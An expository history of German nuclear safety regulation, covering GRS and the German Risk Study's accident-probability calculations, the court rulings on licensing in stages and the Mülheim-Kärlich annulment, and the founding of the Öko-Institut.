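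The reviewers heard two explanations for the federal bodies' shortage of engineers. Federal work is rather remote from machines, which may put engineers off, and industry pays better. The reviewers warned that the shortage could affect the "analytical culture" of the federal bodies and suggested that the authorities try to recruit enough engineers. The states had less difficulty because they could offer practical work on plants and often more flexible conditions than industry.

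The reviewers found the lack of engineers in the federal ministry, which relies mainly on GRS, whereas critics tend to worry about state officials who sign whatever the TÜV gives them. If the ministry uses a federal instruction to overrule a state in a technical dispute, it may have to trust GRS's judgement more than it would like. The reviewers noted that some federal staff had previously worked for expert organisations, which partly made up for the shortage. They can read an expert opinion critically, although they may share their former colleagues' way of thinking.

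The German Environment Ministry responded positively in a press release titled *German system of regulatory supervision for nuclear facilities meets international requirements*. It said the review had confirmed that the German regulatory body met international standards and that the authorities were mature and competent. This was a fair summary of the overall result, though a ministry could be expected to emphasise the favourable findings. The advice about engineers was formally only a suggestion, because the IAEA reserves recommendations for matters directly relevant to safety and uses suggestions for improvements that a country does not need in order to meet its requirements.

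Seven regulators returned in October 2023 to see what had changed. The German Environment Ministry had already set out its response to each point in *ARM IRRS Follow-up Mission Germany 2023* (2023). According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Follow-up Mission to the Federal Republic of Germany* (2023), the team considered all six recommendations and 23 of the 25 suggestions closed. The two still open concerned management systems in some state authorities and the rules for waste repositories, so the reviewers no longer saw the shortage of engineers as an open issue.

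The staffing figures BMUKN published in 2025 do not settle the matter, because they put engineers and natural scientists in one category. The expert organisations working for the states told the 2019 reviewers that they expected to lose many staff as nuclear power ended, while GRS did not. GRS also holds regular seminars for officials, particularly younger ones, on the federal ministry's behalf, so some of the people who will have to judge its advice are learning about reactor safety from GRS.

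## GRS and the German Risk Study

The reactor safety institute that the TÜVs founded in 1965 wrote expert opinions on nuclear plants, while a separate laboratory in Garching, near Munich, researched reactor control and plant safety. On 26 May 1976, representatives of the federation, the states and the TÜVs agreed to merge the two. The new company, the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), started work in Cologne and Garching in January 1977 with about 400 employees, 300 of them technical and scientific experts. It added "Anlagen" (installations) to its name in the early 1990s, when it took on more work outside nuclear power.

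### One company for research and expert opinions

GRS's anniversary brochure, *The first 40 years*, lists the link between research and expert opinions among the company's lasting strengths. An engineer assessing an emergency cooling system needs to know how water and steam behave in a broken pipe, and in the 1970s much of that still had to be determined by experiment. Researchers, in turn, learn from expert work which questions matter in licensing.

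The timing probably mattered too. Operators brought twelve power reactors into service in GRS's first decade, and large crowds demonstrated against plants at Wyhl and Brokdorf. The federal government had to defend its oversight of the states, and it needed advisers who did not already work for the state ministries. GRS met this need only in part, because the TÜVs became co-owners.

The federal government and the TÜVs own equal shares in GRS, but the small stakes of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia give the public owners a majority of 53.85 per cent, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *Global Research for Safety*. The federal government and the TÜVs can each fill five seats on the supervisory board, and the two states one each. The board appoints and dismisses the two managing directors, who need its consent for research programmes and financial plans. The federal government cannot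 outvote the TÜVs on its own, but it can with the support of both states.

GRS earns its money from contracts. An undated older profile, atomic-energy.ru's *Data & Facts*, puts them at about 47 million euros a year and lists federal ministries and the Federal Office for Radiation Protection as the main customers. Revenue in 2015 was 53 million euros. Most of this money is public because most of GRS's work concerns reactors in general and cannot be billed to a single operator, and because the federal ministry may not pass on the cost of its own oversight. *Data & Facts* also lists Germanischer Lloyd, a ship classification society, as a co-owner alongside the TÜVs.

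### What GRS does that a TÜV does not

A TÜV examines particular plants for a particular state ministry, while GRS uses information notices (Weiterleitungsnachrichten) to pass on lessons from problems at one plant to the others. It sent out the first in 1981 and had written about 400 by the end of 2016. The notices warn operators and recommend improvements, and they also go to authorities and experts. The recommendations are not binding, so a state authority still has to decide whether to act on them.

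GRS also develops computer programs that simulate accidents, including ATHLET, which calculates how a reactor's cooling circuits behave. In 1987 it set up a simulated control room in Garching to test measures against accidents beyond those a plant's designers had planned for. Since 1992 it has checked reportable events for "precursors", meaning events that raised the probability of core damage above a certain level. Studying precursors partly makes up for the shortage of real accidents to learn from.

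Some of GRS's other tasks fit less well with expert work. In 1978 the research ministry made GRS its project management agency for reactor safety research. GRS helped plan the ministry's programmes and oversaw projects at other institutions while doing the same kind of research itself. Until 1989 it also ran the office of the Reactor Safety Commission. The new Federal Office for Radiation Protection then took over that work and some of the staff.

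In 1982, GRS, the Bavarian TÜV and a radiation research organisation formed a joint working group to assess the reprocessing plant planned at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. An authority that consults such a group gets more expertise but loses the chance to compare separate opinions.

### Calculating accidents that have not happened

In the spring of 1976 the federal research ministry ordered a study of how often serious accidents could be expected in German nuclear plants and how many people they would harm. GRS was the main contractor, and the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe calculated how a radioactive release would affect the population. The study was modelled on the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, which was the first detailed attempt to calculate the risk of a complex technology.

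The ministry did not want to simply adopt the American results, because German reactors differed in design and the population density was about ten times higher than in the United States, and three times higher close to the plants. In Phase A, the first part of the study, the analysts kept to the American methods so they could compare the results. They left improvements for Phase B.

The German Risk Study examined one plant in detail, unit B at Biblis on the Rhine, a pressurised water reactor that started up in 1976. To estimate the risk for the whole country, it treated 25 plants at 19 sites, including some under construction or awaiting a licence, as technically identical to Biblis B. This was a considerable simplification, because several of the 25 were boiling water reactors. GRS did not complete a comparable analysis of that type until 1993.

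There were no statistics on core melts at such plants, so the analysts had to estimate their frequency from smaller events. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a leaking pipe, and branches into success or failure at each safety function the plant then needs. Each path is a possible accident, and some paths end with the core uncooled.

The analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability of failure at each branch. They start with the failure of a whole system and ask which combinations of smaller failures could cause it. An emergency pump might not run because it is broken or because it has no power. If the system has four parallel lines and needs only one, it fails only if all four do. The analysts trace the causes down to single valves and switches, whose failure rates they take from operating records as far as possible.

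Parallel lines look extremely reliable in such a calculation. If each of four lines failed independently once in 100 demands, all four would fail together once in 100 million demands. But the pumps may share an oil supply, or the same maintenance team may have made the same mistake on each. Engineers call the resulting failures common cause failures. Few have been observed, and operators normally remove a cause once they have found it, so the analysts had to estimate how often the next, unknown cause would appear.

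### One small leak

The most important accident in Phase A began with a small leak in a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water. Birkhofer, in *The German Risk Study for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives the numbers. Adolf Birkhofer was one of GRS's two managing directors and led the study. His team expected such a leak 0.0027 times a year in each reactor, or once in about 370 years. They put the probability that the necessary safety functions would then fail at 0.021, about one in 48. The frequency of a core melt from this cause is the product:

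0.0027 × 0.021 = 0.000057 a year, or once in about 17,500 reactor-years.

The second factor was surprisingly high for a nuclear safety system. After a small leak, the plant has to remove heat through the steam generators, and at Biblis the operators had to start and control this process themselves, so they might do it too late or get it wrong. A large pipe break, the accident designers had studied most, contributed far less because it is rarer and the plant's automatic systems were built to cope with it.

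Phase A estimated that all the accident sequences together would cause about 0.00009 core melts a year per reactor, or one in roughly 11,000 years. Small leaks accounted for more than 60 per cent of the total.

In Phase B GRS divided small leaks into size classes and recalculated them. The most important class was holes of 2 to 12 square centimetres, at most about four centimetres across. GRS's *German Risk Study Nuclear Power Plants Phase B* (1990) put their expected frequency at 0.0028 a year, almost the same as before. The failure probability had fallen to 0.0011, mainly because Biblis had partly automated the controlled cooldown after a small leak. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.000003 a year, or one such failure in about 330,000 reactor-years.

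The analysts then asked what the operators could still do after the safety systems had failed. In about 2.2 of the 3 cases per million reactor-years, the fault lay on the steam generator side. The crew would have about an hour to release steam, lower the pressure and feed the steam generators in some other way, for example with fire pumps. GRS assumed that such measures would work 99 times out of 100, which left about 0.02 cases. In the remaining 0.7 cases, the emergency cooling of the reactor itself had failed, and the operators could only make sure that the core melted at low rather than high pressure. GRS therefore estimated that this leak would lead to a core melt about once in 1.4 million reactor-years.

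The factors differ in reliability. No pressurised water reactor had ever had a leak in a coolant pipe that required its emergency cooling systems, so GRS estimated the first factor from the number of years without such a leak. It derived the second from fault trees and operating data for real components. The 99 per cent was an assumption about what a crew would do in an emergency, made before the operator had finished writing the procedures.

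### From a melted core to deaths

A core melt does little harm outside the plant if the containment, the steel shell around the reactor, holds long enough. The Phase A team therefore sorted accidents into eight release categories, six of them for core melts. The frequencies below are for one reactor.

| Category | What happens to the containment | Release begins after | Per million reactor-years |
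|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A steam explosion destroys it | 1 hour | 2 |
| 2 | Large leak (300 mm across) | 1 hour | 0.6 |
| 3 | Medium leak (80 mm) | 2 hours | 0.6 |
| 4 | Small leak (25 mm) | 2 hours | 3 |
| 5 | Pressure breaks it late, filters fail | 25 hours | 20 |
| 6 | Pressure breaks it late | 25 hours | 70 |

Categories 7 and 8 covered accidents in which the core did not melt. In about 95 per cent of core melts, the containment would fail only after a day, which would allow time for much of the radioactive material to settle inside and for people nearby to leave.

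The estimated frequency of category 1, the worst, rested on a guess about steam explosions, which can occur when molten fuel falls into water. Birkhofer called an explosion strong enough to destroy the containment extremely unlikely, but his team followed the Americans in assuming that one would occur in two per cent of core melts. At 90 core melts per million reactor-years, that gives 1.8 such explosions per million reactor-years, which is nearly all of the category's estimated frequency.

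For all 25 plants together, the expected frequency of a core melt was about once in 400 years. If a core melted, there was a one in 16 chance that the containment would fail badly enough to cause potentially lethal doses. Even then, the weather and the distribution of the population would lead to early deaths only one time in ten. Multiplying the three factors gives one accident with early deaths in 64,000 years of running all the plants, which Birkhofer rounded to an annual frequency of about one in 100,000.

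The team assumed that any radiation dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, so an accident that killed nobody at first could still cause many cancer deaths over the following decades. On average, about half the late effects might occur outside Germany. Birkhofer compared the late deaths with those from natural radiation, which by the same calculation causes more than 50,000 cancer deaths in Germany over a 71-year lifetime. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is not a reason to accept additional deaths from a power station.

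Birkhofer presented the deaths as curves showing how often an accident would kill at least a given number of people, with 90 per cent confidence limits at selected points. His article gave precise figures for how rare a disaster was supposed to be, but the text named no maximum number of deaths, so readers had to work out the size of a disaster from a graph.

### What changed in Phase B

Work on Phase B began in 1981, and in 1985 the research ministry asked GRS to complete it. The results appeared in the summer of 1989. The table compares the frequencies of the main accident sequences in which the safety systems fail, again per million reactor-years.

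| Cause | Phase A | Phase B |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks in a coolant pipe | 57 | 3.7 |
| Loss of outside electricity supply | 13 | 2.2 |
| Main feedwater and main heat sink fail together | under 0.1 | 6.7 |
| All causes inside the plant | 86 | 26 |

The estimated frequency of core melts fell between Phase A and Phase B partly because the plant had been improved and partly because the analysts understood it better. In Phase A they had counted a core melt whenever fewer systems worked than the licensing rules required. For Phase B they used new experiments and computer programs to find out how much cooling a reactor needs, which was often less than the rules assumed. The plant had therefore always been safer than Phase A suggested.

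The third row shows that the calculation could also underestimate a risk. Biblis had lost its main feedwater and its main heat sink together several times in its first years. The Phase A analysts knew of these events but misjudged them as start-up problems and left them out. Operating experience after 1980 showed that they still occurred about 0.29 times a year, or once in three and a half years. In Phase B they became the largest single contribution, about a quarter of the total.

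With fires, floods, earthquakes and aircraft crashes, the Phase B total came to 29 per million reactor-years. The emergency measures then reduced the expected frequency of core melts to 3.6 per million, and of melts at high pressure to about 0.45. The reduction from 29 to 3.6 depended heavily on the crew. If half of the rescues that GRS counted as successful had failed, the core melt frequency would have been about 16 per million.

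GRS also changed its view of what might destroy the containment. After calculations with ten tonnes of molten fuel, the team dismissed the possibility of a steam explosion violent enough to break both the reactor vessel and the containment. It had previously estimated that rising pressure would burst the containment after 25 hours, but now found that the pressure would take several days to build up, which left time to release it through filters. The team took hydrogen more seriously than before, because a melting core produces more than a tonne of it within hours, and the containment might not survive if the gas burned late. A core melting at high pressure could also throw the reactor vessel upwards with enough force to damage the containment.

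GRS could not say how probable these events were, and it did not calculate release frequencies or repeat the calculation of deaths. If half the core melts ended in early containment failure, the worst kind of release would be about as frequent as in Phase A. GRS expected a lower frequency if engineers could prevent large hydrogen fires, but the technical plans for doing so did not exist yet. Phase B therefore gave much stronger support to the claim that core melts had become less likely than to the claim that people near a plant were safer by the same factor.

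### Objections to the method

GRS conceded most of the technical objections itself. Nobody can prove that an event tree contains every important accident, so the total may be too low by an unknown amount. The analysts could quantify the uncertainty in pump failure rates, but they did not quantify it in their accident simulations or carry it through to the emergency measures and core melts. They often used a simple estimate for the probability that a person under stress makes a mistake.

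The study excluded some risks from the start, above all sabotage and other deliberate attacks. These are hard to fit into its method because an attacker chooses when and where to strike and may disable several lines at once. A low calculated frequency of simultaneous failure is therefore little reassurance against an attack.

Phase A's results also agreed broadly with those of the American study. Ian Wall of the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research organisation, wrote in the foreword to GRS's *German Risk Study* (1981) that the similarity gave some confidence that the American work contained no major errors. He thought the German team had in effect reviewed it in depth. But the Germans had deliberately used the American methods, so an error in those methods could easily have passed into both studies.

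Wall's more useful advice was to pay less attention to the final figure and more to the accident sequences that contributed most to it. The ranking of these sequences is less sensitive to errors that affect the whole calculation, and engineers can do something about the sequences themselves.

### Changes to the plant

GRS discussed interim results during the study, and Biblis changed its equipment before the final report appeared. As of November 1977, the most important accident sequence in the study was one in which a relief valve opened to lower the reactor pressure and then failed to close. Improvements at the plant made this considerably less likely. Sixteen months later, a relief valve that stuck open played a central part in the partial core melt at Three Mile Island in the United States. The German study had already identified this danger by calculation, which is perhaps the best argument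 for the method.

Besides automating the cooldown after small leaks, Biblis added a way to restore power from the grid if its emergency diesel generators failed. Phase B prompted further changes, including water level indicators in each section of the ring-shaped space around the containment, where important safety pumps stand. A burst service water pipe could have flooded this space with water from the Rhine in just under 15 minutes, and the indicators were meant to help the crew shut off the leaking line in time.

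For the emergency measures, the operator planned to install connections for mobile pumps, a water level probe inside the reactor vessel, valves with their own batteries that the crew could open in a power failure, and a filtered vent for the containment. GRS treated changes planned for the near future as already in place if the operator had submitted valid documents. The results therefore described the planned state of Biblis, which differed slightly from the plant running in 1989.

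### The study in public argument

Research minister Volker Hauff presented Phase A at a press conference on 14 August 1979, less than five months after the Three Mile Island accident. In his preface he wrote that the German results confirmed the American finding that the accident risk of nuclear power was relatively small, especially compared with other everyday risks. He also warned that the error limit was "still very large" and advised caution with the absolute figures.

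Hauff also concluded, seven years before the explosion at Chernobyl, that reactor safety was a matter for international agreement. He reasoned that if half the late deaths from a German accident might occur abroad, Germans could also die from an accident in a neighbouring country.

The minister invited qualified groups to help with Phase B, "even those that are skeptical about nuclear energy", and asked for critical comments, which suggests that he wanted more than an advertisement for nuclear power. The demand for critical expertise soon extended to the fast breeder at Kalkar, where opponents produced their own risk study alongside GRS's.

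After Chernobyl, the public began to look to GRS to explain what had happened in Ukraine and what it meant for them. Even people who doubted GRS's calculations about Biblis needed such an explanation. GRS's first report on the accident, in June 1986, reached a circulation of more than 50,000, not least because it explained the radiological effects in Germany. GRS specialists also answered several thousand questions from journalists and citizens.

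### Independent of whom?

The research ministry, which paid for both phases, also promoted nuclear power. It published the study through the publishing house of TÜV Rheinland. GRS (1980) credits the first technical volume only to GRS employees. Birkhofer led the study while he was managing director of GRS and chairman of the Reactor Safety Commission, which advised the government.

The content of the study is the best evidence against a whitewash. GRS told a ministry that favoured nuclear power that a core melt in one of 25 plants was to be expected about once in 400 years, and that operators might fail to cope with even a small leak. It also published its fault trees and failure rates, so critics could challenge them. This is weaker evidence against a shared outlook, which affects the assumptions that nobody thinks to question. In a volume that GRS published after Chernobyl, a speaker praised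 the outstanding safety record of "our" nuclear plants and regretted that the accident had interrupted nuclear power's progress towards normality. Opponents of nuclear power would have noticed the word "our", although one speaker does not represent several hundred employees.

Two of GRS's directors later ran the government department that used its advice. Walter Hohlefelder, who had joined the management in 1985, left in September 1986 to head the department for reactor safety and radiation protection in the newly founded environment ministry. His successor at GRS, Gerald Hennenhöfer, took over the same department in 1994 after seven years as commercial and legal director. The head of that department has to decide when GRS's advice is good enough and when to ask somebody else, which is harder if he was recently responsible for the company's success.

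In their defence, neither man was the company's scientific head, and the ministry gained a department head who knew how expert opinions are produced and could tell thorough ones from hurried ones. Few Germans outside the industry and its examiners had that knowledge. But the ministry could have used it less awkwardly, for example by having someone who had never worked at GRS decide on contracts with the company.

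The TÜVs' shareholding raises a different problem. If GRS investigates an event at a plant and concludes that the TÜV there overlooked a defect, it criticises one of its owners, and the TÜVs have a say in who runs GRS. However, they cannot appoint a director if the public owners jointly oppose the choice, and GRS gets most of its money from federal bodies. GRS's brochure, the older profile and GRS's *Legal information* also show that parliamentary state secretaries of the environment ministry from three parties, including the Greens, have chaired the supervisory board. If GRS has a reason to be cautious, it is more likely fear of displeasing the federal government than fear of the TÜVs.

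GRS has shown that it can deliver an unwelcome finding. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, it led a group of western and East German experts who examined the Soviet-designed reactors at Greifswald and in 1990 recommended shutting down units 2 and 3. Those reactors had no West German manufacturer to defend them and no TÜV had approved them, so the case is weak evidence of how GRS would have judged a plant that one of GRS's owners had been inspecting for twenty years.

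## Mülheim-Kärlich and licensing in stages

The German Risk Study had no formal role in licensing. State ministries decided on each plant separately, usually granting a partial licence (Teilgenehmigung) for one stage of construction or operation at a time. This let building start early, but it committed a ministry to a reactor before its design was finished. At Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine near Koblenz, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first partial licence in 1988, when the plant was already producing electricity.

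### Why ministries approved plants in steps

Mülheim-Kärlich was built from 1975 to 1986. If the ministry had required the complete design before construction began, the company would have had to pay for it without knowing whether it could build anything, and parts of the design would have been out of date before anyone used them. With a partial licence, the company could lay foundations while its engineers worked on the control systems. Licensing in stages also had a safety advantage, because the ministry could judge each later component by the knowledge available at that time. The plant eventually had at least six partial licences.

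A ministry that licenses a plant in stages may approve the foundations and find out years later that it cannot approve the reactor. German law therefore makes a partial licence depend on a provisional positive judgement on the whole plant (vorläufiges positives Gesamturteil). The ministry must examine the entire project as far as the documents allow and conclude that it will be able to license the construction and operation of the complete plant. This is why the authorised expert assesses the concept of the whole plant first and the details later.

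A similar rule applies to ordinary factories. LAI's *Vollzugshinweise „Verfahrensbeschleunigung durch Teilgenehmigung und vorzeitigen Beginn“* (2026), guidance from federal and state pollution-control officials on speeding up approvals, discusses three conditions for a partial licence. The applicant must have a legitimate interest in proceeding by stages, the part itself must be lawful, and the provisional assessment of the whole must be positive.

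The ministry's first judgement is provisional, but the ministry must keep to it in later stages unless the detailed plans show a problem that was not visible in the concept, or the facts or the state of science have changed. It cannot refuse the next licence merely because an official now judges the same documents differently.

Refusal is harder still by the last stage, because the company has spent nearly all the project's money and a refusal would leave a finished power station idle. A ministry that withdraws a licence it has already granted normally has to pay compensation. The expert also finds it harder to object, because a negative opinion on the fifth stage may contradict its own favourable opinion on the first.

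Once a partial licence is final, neighbours cannot object to later stages on grounds they could have raised against the earlier one. Residents who feared the reactor therefore had to challenge the licence for its foundations, years before the details that worried them had been worked out.

The legal scholar Papier (1981) described how authorities declared their licences immediately enforceable, so a company could keep building while the main lawsuit against the licence continued. Opponents then had to ask the court for an interim order to halt the work. If they failed, the court might not reach a final decision until the plant was complete.

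### Who decides which risk is acceptable

Under the general law on averting danger, officials can usually judge from everyday experience how likely harm is. Marburger (1981) pointed out that in technical safety law they have to rely on experts instead. This gives an authorised expert great influence, but it leaves open who decides when experts disagree, and who decides whether a risk is too large when they agree on its size.

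The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this on 8 August 1978, in a case about the fast breeder at Kalkar, a reactor designed to produce plutonium fuel as it ran. *Kalkar Case 1* (Kommers, 1997) gives the main passages of the decision in English. The authorities had granted a first partial licence in December 1972, and a farm owner who lived within a mile of the site sued. The lower administrative court rejected his claim. The higher court for North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament itself should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague.

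The constitutional judges upheld the Act. Parliament had taken the basic decision to allow nuclear power, breeders included, and could leave the details to the executive. They compared the standards that a law can use for technology:

- "Generally recognised technical rules" are easy to apply, because officials only have to find out what most practitioners think, but such rules lag behind new developments.
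- The "state of the art" does not depend on general recognition, which keeps it more current and makes it harder for officials and courts to establish.
- The Atomic Energy Act goes further, because its test refers to existing scientific knowledge.

The judges thought that rigid safety rules would protect people less well, and accepted some legal uncertainty as the price of avoiding them.

They also accepted a residual risk. An authority may license a reactor even if nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but an accident must be as unlikely as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the less likely it must be. The executive has to decide what kind and amount of risk is acceptable. In the German Risk Study, GRS could therefore estimate how often a small leak would lead to a core melt, but only a ministry could decide whether that was rare enough to license a plant.

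The Kalkar decision left the role of the courts in individual licensing cases less clear. Its best-known passage on judicial restraint, in which the judges declined to substitute their judgement for that of the political branches, concerned the choice to develop breeders at all. In 1981 Kuhnt (1981) still described official decisions on large projects as comprehensively subject to judicial review, and thought that the Kalkar decision had greatly reduced the authorities' discretion in nuclear law. (A second Kalkar judgment, in 1990, concerned federal instructions to the states.)

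### Wyhl and the pressure vessel

The Federal Administrative Court settled the question in a case about Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine in Baden. Opponents had occupied the building site there for nine months in 1975 (Winter 2012, *Aufstieg und Fall der Kernenergie in Deutschland*), and the Öko-Institut grew out of their protest.

In 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg annulled the first partial licence for the Wyhl plant. The judges considered a shell necessary to contain the reactor pressure vessel if it burst, and the plans did not include one. The experts on the other side held that careful manufacture and testing made a burst practically impossible. The court was overruling the official experts on pressure vessels, the field in which the TÜVs had the longest experience.

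The higher administrative court in Mannheim reversed the decision in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the licence on 19 December 1985. According to a 2008 legal text, the federal judges, referring to the Kalkar decision, held that the executive is responsible for evaluating scientific disputes and assessing the resulting risk, and that a court may not replace this evaluation with its own. The text is quoted in a statement of claim from a lawsuit over Biblis, which the doctors' organisation IPPNW published.

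A court can still examine whether the authority investigated everything relevant, considered the scientific views that deserved attention, and avoided arbitrary judgement. After 1985, a judge in a case like Wyhl would review the ministry's reasons for ruling out a pressure vessel burst instead of deciding whether one could happen. The judge would ask whether the ministry had looked at the research, including work by scientists who disagreed with its experts, and whether its reasons were coherent.

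There are good reasons for this restraint. If each court set its own safety standard, companies could not predict which standard they would have to meet. Ministers, unlike judges, also answer to a parliament for the risks they accept. But the restraint disadvantages neighbours, who can lose even when their scientific argument is better, provided that the ministry considered it properly before rejecting it. Officials who cannot repeat a TÜV's calculation also may not understand the matter much better than the judges who defer to them.

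Judges defer to the ministry, not to the expert. If the ministry has not made the judgement that the law assigns to it, the court has nothing to defer to, however good the expert's work. Wyhl's licence survived although the plant was never built, whereas Mülheim-Kärlich was built but lost its licence.

### From the first licence to start-up

Rhineland-Palatinate granted the first partial licence for Mülheim-Kärlich on 9 January 1975. The Reactor Safety Commission had already discussed the plant at several meetings, according to *AKW Mülheim-Kärlich* (Hüser 1990), a question to the federal government from Hüser and other Green members. The reactor followed a design by the American manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, and the operator was a subsidiary of the electricity company RWE. Investigations of the ground led the company to move the reactor building from its originally planned position.

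RWE Power's *Sicherheitsbericht Stilllegung und Abbau des Kernkraftwerks Mülheim-Kärlich* (2003) later put the population within ten kilometres of the site at about 231,000, a density more than three times the national average. One resident asked the courts to halt construction while her lawsuit was pending, the kind of interim proceeding that Papier described. When they refused, she turned to the Constitutional Court.

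The Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in 1979, but its reasoning helped later plaintiffs. The judges held that the state's duty to protect life and health also applies to the licensing procedure. The rules that let residents read the documents and object to them help protect fundamental rights, so an authority that disregards these rules may violate those rights. A ministry therefore could not treat public participation as a formality because its experts had already approved the design.

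The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 involved a reactor by the same manufacturer as Mülheim-Kärlich's. The federal government had the Reactor Safety Commission review all German plants, including Mülheim-Kärlich, which was still under construction. The commission recommended individual improvements but saw no need for a different safety system.

The higher administrative court in Koblenz temporarily stopped the finished plant in autumn 1986 because it lacked a separate licence under pollution-control law. Commercial operation began in August 1987.

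### What the experts had examined

Shortly before, Social Democrats in the Bundestag, among them the former research minister Volker Hauff, had asked the federal government about the plant's safety. The answer, in the Bundesregierung's *Sicherheit des Atomkraftwerks Mülheim-Kärlich* (1987), shows how much technical checking lay behind the licences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry, had raised four objections to Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the government replied to each:

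| Objection | The government's reply | Evidence it cited |
|---|---|---|
| The steam generators hold little water and react strongly to small disturbances | True of the type, but the control system suits it | Calculations, simulations and start-up tests |
| The pressuriser, which keeps the cooling water under pressure, is too small, so safety valves open too often | The one at Mülheim-Kärlich is larger | Comparison with reactors of the German manufacturer Kraftwerk Union |
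| Heat stress could break pipes | The choice of materials and the shape of components allow for it | Expert opinions and calculations |
| The integrated control system is prone to failure and could overwhelm the operators | A separate protection system takes priority, and the crew need not act for 30 minutes | The applicant's studies, which the expert checked, and start-up tests |

The integrated control system coordinated the reactor, steam generators and turbines. The expert checked the company's own analysis of what would happen if the system failed, but the start-up tests provided some evidence independent of the company's calculations.

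GRS had also examined the design's record abroad. In December 1985 the control system failed at Rancho Seco, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in California. The crew could not operate the emergency feedwater valves from the control room, because these depended on the failed system, and could not shut off the water by closing valves on site. The plant also had no valves to isolate the main steam lines. GRS concluded that a comparable sequence was not to be expected at Mülheim-Kärlich, which had such valves and separate controls for its emergency feedwater. It also compiled American risk studies and found that, given the uncertainty of the method, the results for Babcock & Wilcox plants did not differ significantly from those for other American makes.

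Mülheim-Kärlich had no risk study of its own. The government justified this by saying that the study of Biblis B was a research project outside the licensing procedure. International teams were due to inspect three other German plants by the end of 1987, but the government had no plans for such an inspection at Mülheim-Kärlich.

The Social Democrats pointed out that the American plants of this type were much smaller, and asked whether the difference created new safety problems. The government answered that the German licensing procedure had ensured that the design met every requirement arising from the plant's size. It also cited operating experience from Kraftwerk Union reactors, whose output had roughly doubled over the years without fundamentally new problems. The first part of the answer was circular and reassured only people who already trusted the licensing procedure, in which the Federal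 Administrative Court found a serious fault eighteen months later.

### The judgement that the ministry had not made

The Federal Administrative Court declared the first partial licence unlawful on 9 September 1988, and the plant shut down. Lawyers usually explain the ruling by saying that the ministry had not made its provisional positive judgement on the whole plant for the arrangement that the company went on to build. Moving a reactor building changes the ground under it and its distance from the other buildings, and therefore how it would behave in an earthquake, so the ministry could not assume that its judgement of the old plans covered the new ones.

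To reach this finding, the judges only had to compare what the ministry had decided with what the law required it to decide before the first concrete was poured. They did not have to decide whether the steam generators were too sensitive or whether the pressure vessel could withstand a shock, and they did not find that the reactor was dangerous.

A thorough expert opinion on the new arrangement would not have closed the gap by itself, because officials who file a favourable opinion and let building continue have not yet made a decision. Checks in later stages could not repair the first licence either, because the later licences presupposed a properly approved concept.

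Licensing in stages made the mistake expensive, because a single licence for the finished design might have let the judges find the fault before anyone spent money on construction. Instead, work went ahead during the lawsuit, and by the time the court ruled, thirteen years after the licence was issued, every incentive favoured leaving the plant alone. The court annulled the licence anyway, which is evidence that it could use the limited standard of review it had set itself in the Wyhl case.

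The court did not test the quality of the experts' work. In June 1990, Hüser and the other Greens asked what conditions the Reactor Safety Commission had set for the first partial licence, and when and how the company had met them. The question was sensible, because a recommendation does not protect people unless the ministry checks that the operator has followed it.

### The replacement licence

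Rhineland-Palatinate issued a new first partial licence in 1990. This time the ministry had made the judgement on the right plan that was missing in the 1988 case, but neighbours challenged the investigation behind it, particularly on earthquakes. The Koblenz court annulled the new licence too, and the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the annulment in 1998. The courts found that the ministry had not investigated thoroughly enough how strong an earthquake the plant had to withstand.

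The operator bore much of the loss, although the faults were the ministry's. RWE sued the state for damages but dropped the claim as part of the 2000 agreement on the nuclear phase-out, when it also announced that it would decommission the plant. According to RWE Power, the plant operated for a total of about 370 days at full load. Nuclear Engineering International reported that its remaining production rights of 107.25 terawatt-hours would go to other plants. That is about ten times as much electricity as Mülheim-Kärlich ever produced, assuming an output of 1,200 megawatts.

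RWE's decommissioning application, the *Antrag auf Erteilung einer Stilllegungs- und 1. Abbaugenehmigung für das Kernkraftwerk Mülheim-Kärlich* (2002), lists the plant's partial licences, starting with the second. The Ministerium für Umwelt und Forsten Rheinland-Pfalz approved the first phase of dismantling on 16 July 2004 in its *Genehmigung nach § 7 Abs. 3 des Atomgesetzes* (2004). RWE Power had also planned the dismantling in three steps, but emphasised that each would need an independent licence, not a partial one. Its safety report nevertheless described the whole project from the start.

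## The Öko-Institut and expert opinions from nuclear critics

Residents who opposed a nuclear plant could object during licensing and then sue the state authority, but both required technical arguments. A winegrower at Wyhl who did not want a reactor beside his vines had to show officials or judges that the pressure vessel might burst or that the ministry had overlooked some other danger. He needed a specialist for that, and most Germans who understood reactors worked for manufacturers, electricity companies, state research centres or the few organisations that wrote the official expert opinions.

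### A shortage of experts in Freiburg

From 1976 the dispute over Wyhl moved to the courts. Grießhammer recalls in *40 Jahre Öko-Institut* that the winegrowers, citizens' groups and Freiburg lawyers fighting the plant had trouble finding experts for the trials. Some opponents studied the technology themselves, and they set up an adult education centre on the building site they had occupied.

On 5 November 1977, 27 people founded the Öko-Institut at a conference of the Protestant Academy of Baden. They included lawyers from the anti-nuclear movement, environmentalists, scientists and representatives of the Protestant church, according to the institute's own timeline (Öko-Institut 2017). *Made by Öko-Institut* (Roose 2002) reprints their founding declaration. The institute commissioned this history from the sociologist Jochen Roose, who conducted 36 interviews for it.

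The Öko-Institut's founders complained that citizens at hearings and in court faced a "phalanx" of experts who advised both the administration and industry. They promised to write expert opinions for citizens and to put them in touch with specialists. They also wanted to research alternatives, because they thought preventing damage was not enough.

The institute was to be funded only by donations from individuals, so that it would be independent of government and business. This was a stricter idea of independence than the one behind the Atomic Energy Act, since it ruled out money from the ministry as well as from the operator. But most donors presumably opposed nuclear power, so experts who depended on their money had a strong incentive to look for faults and little incentive to report finding none.

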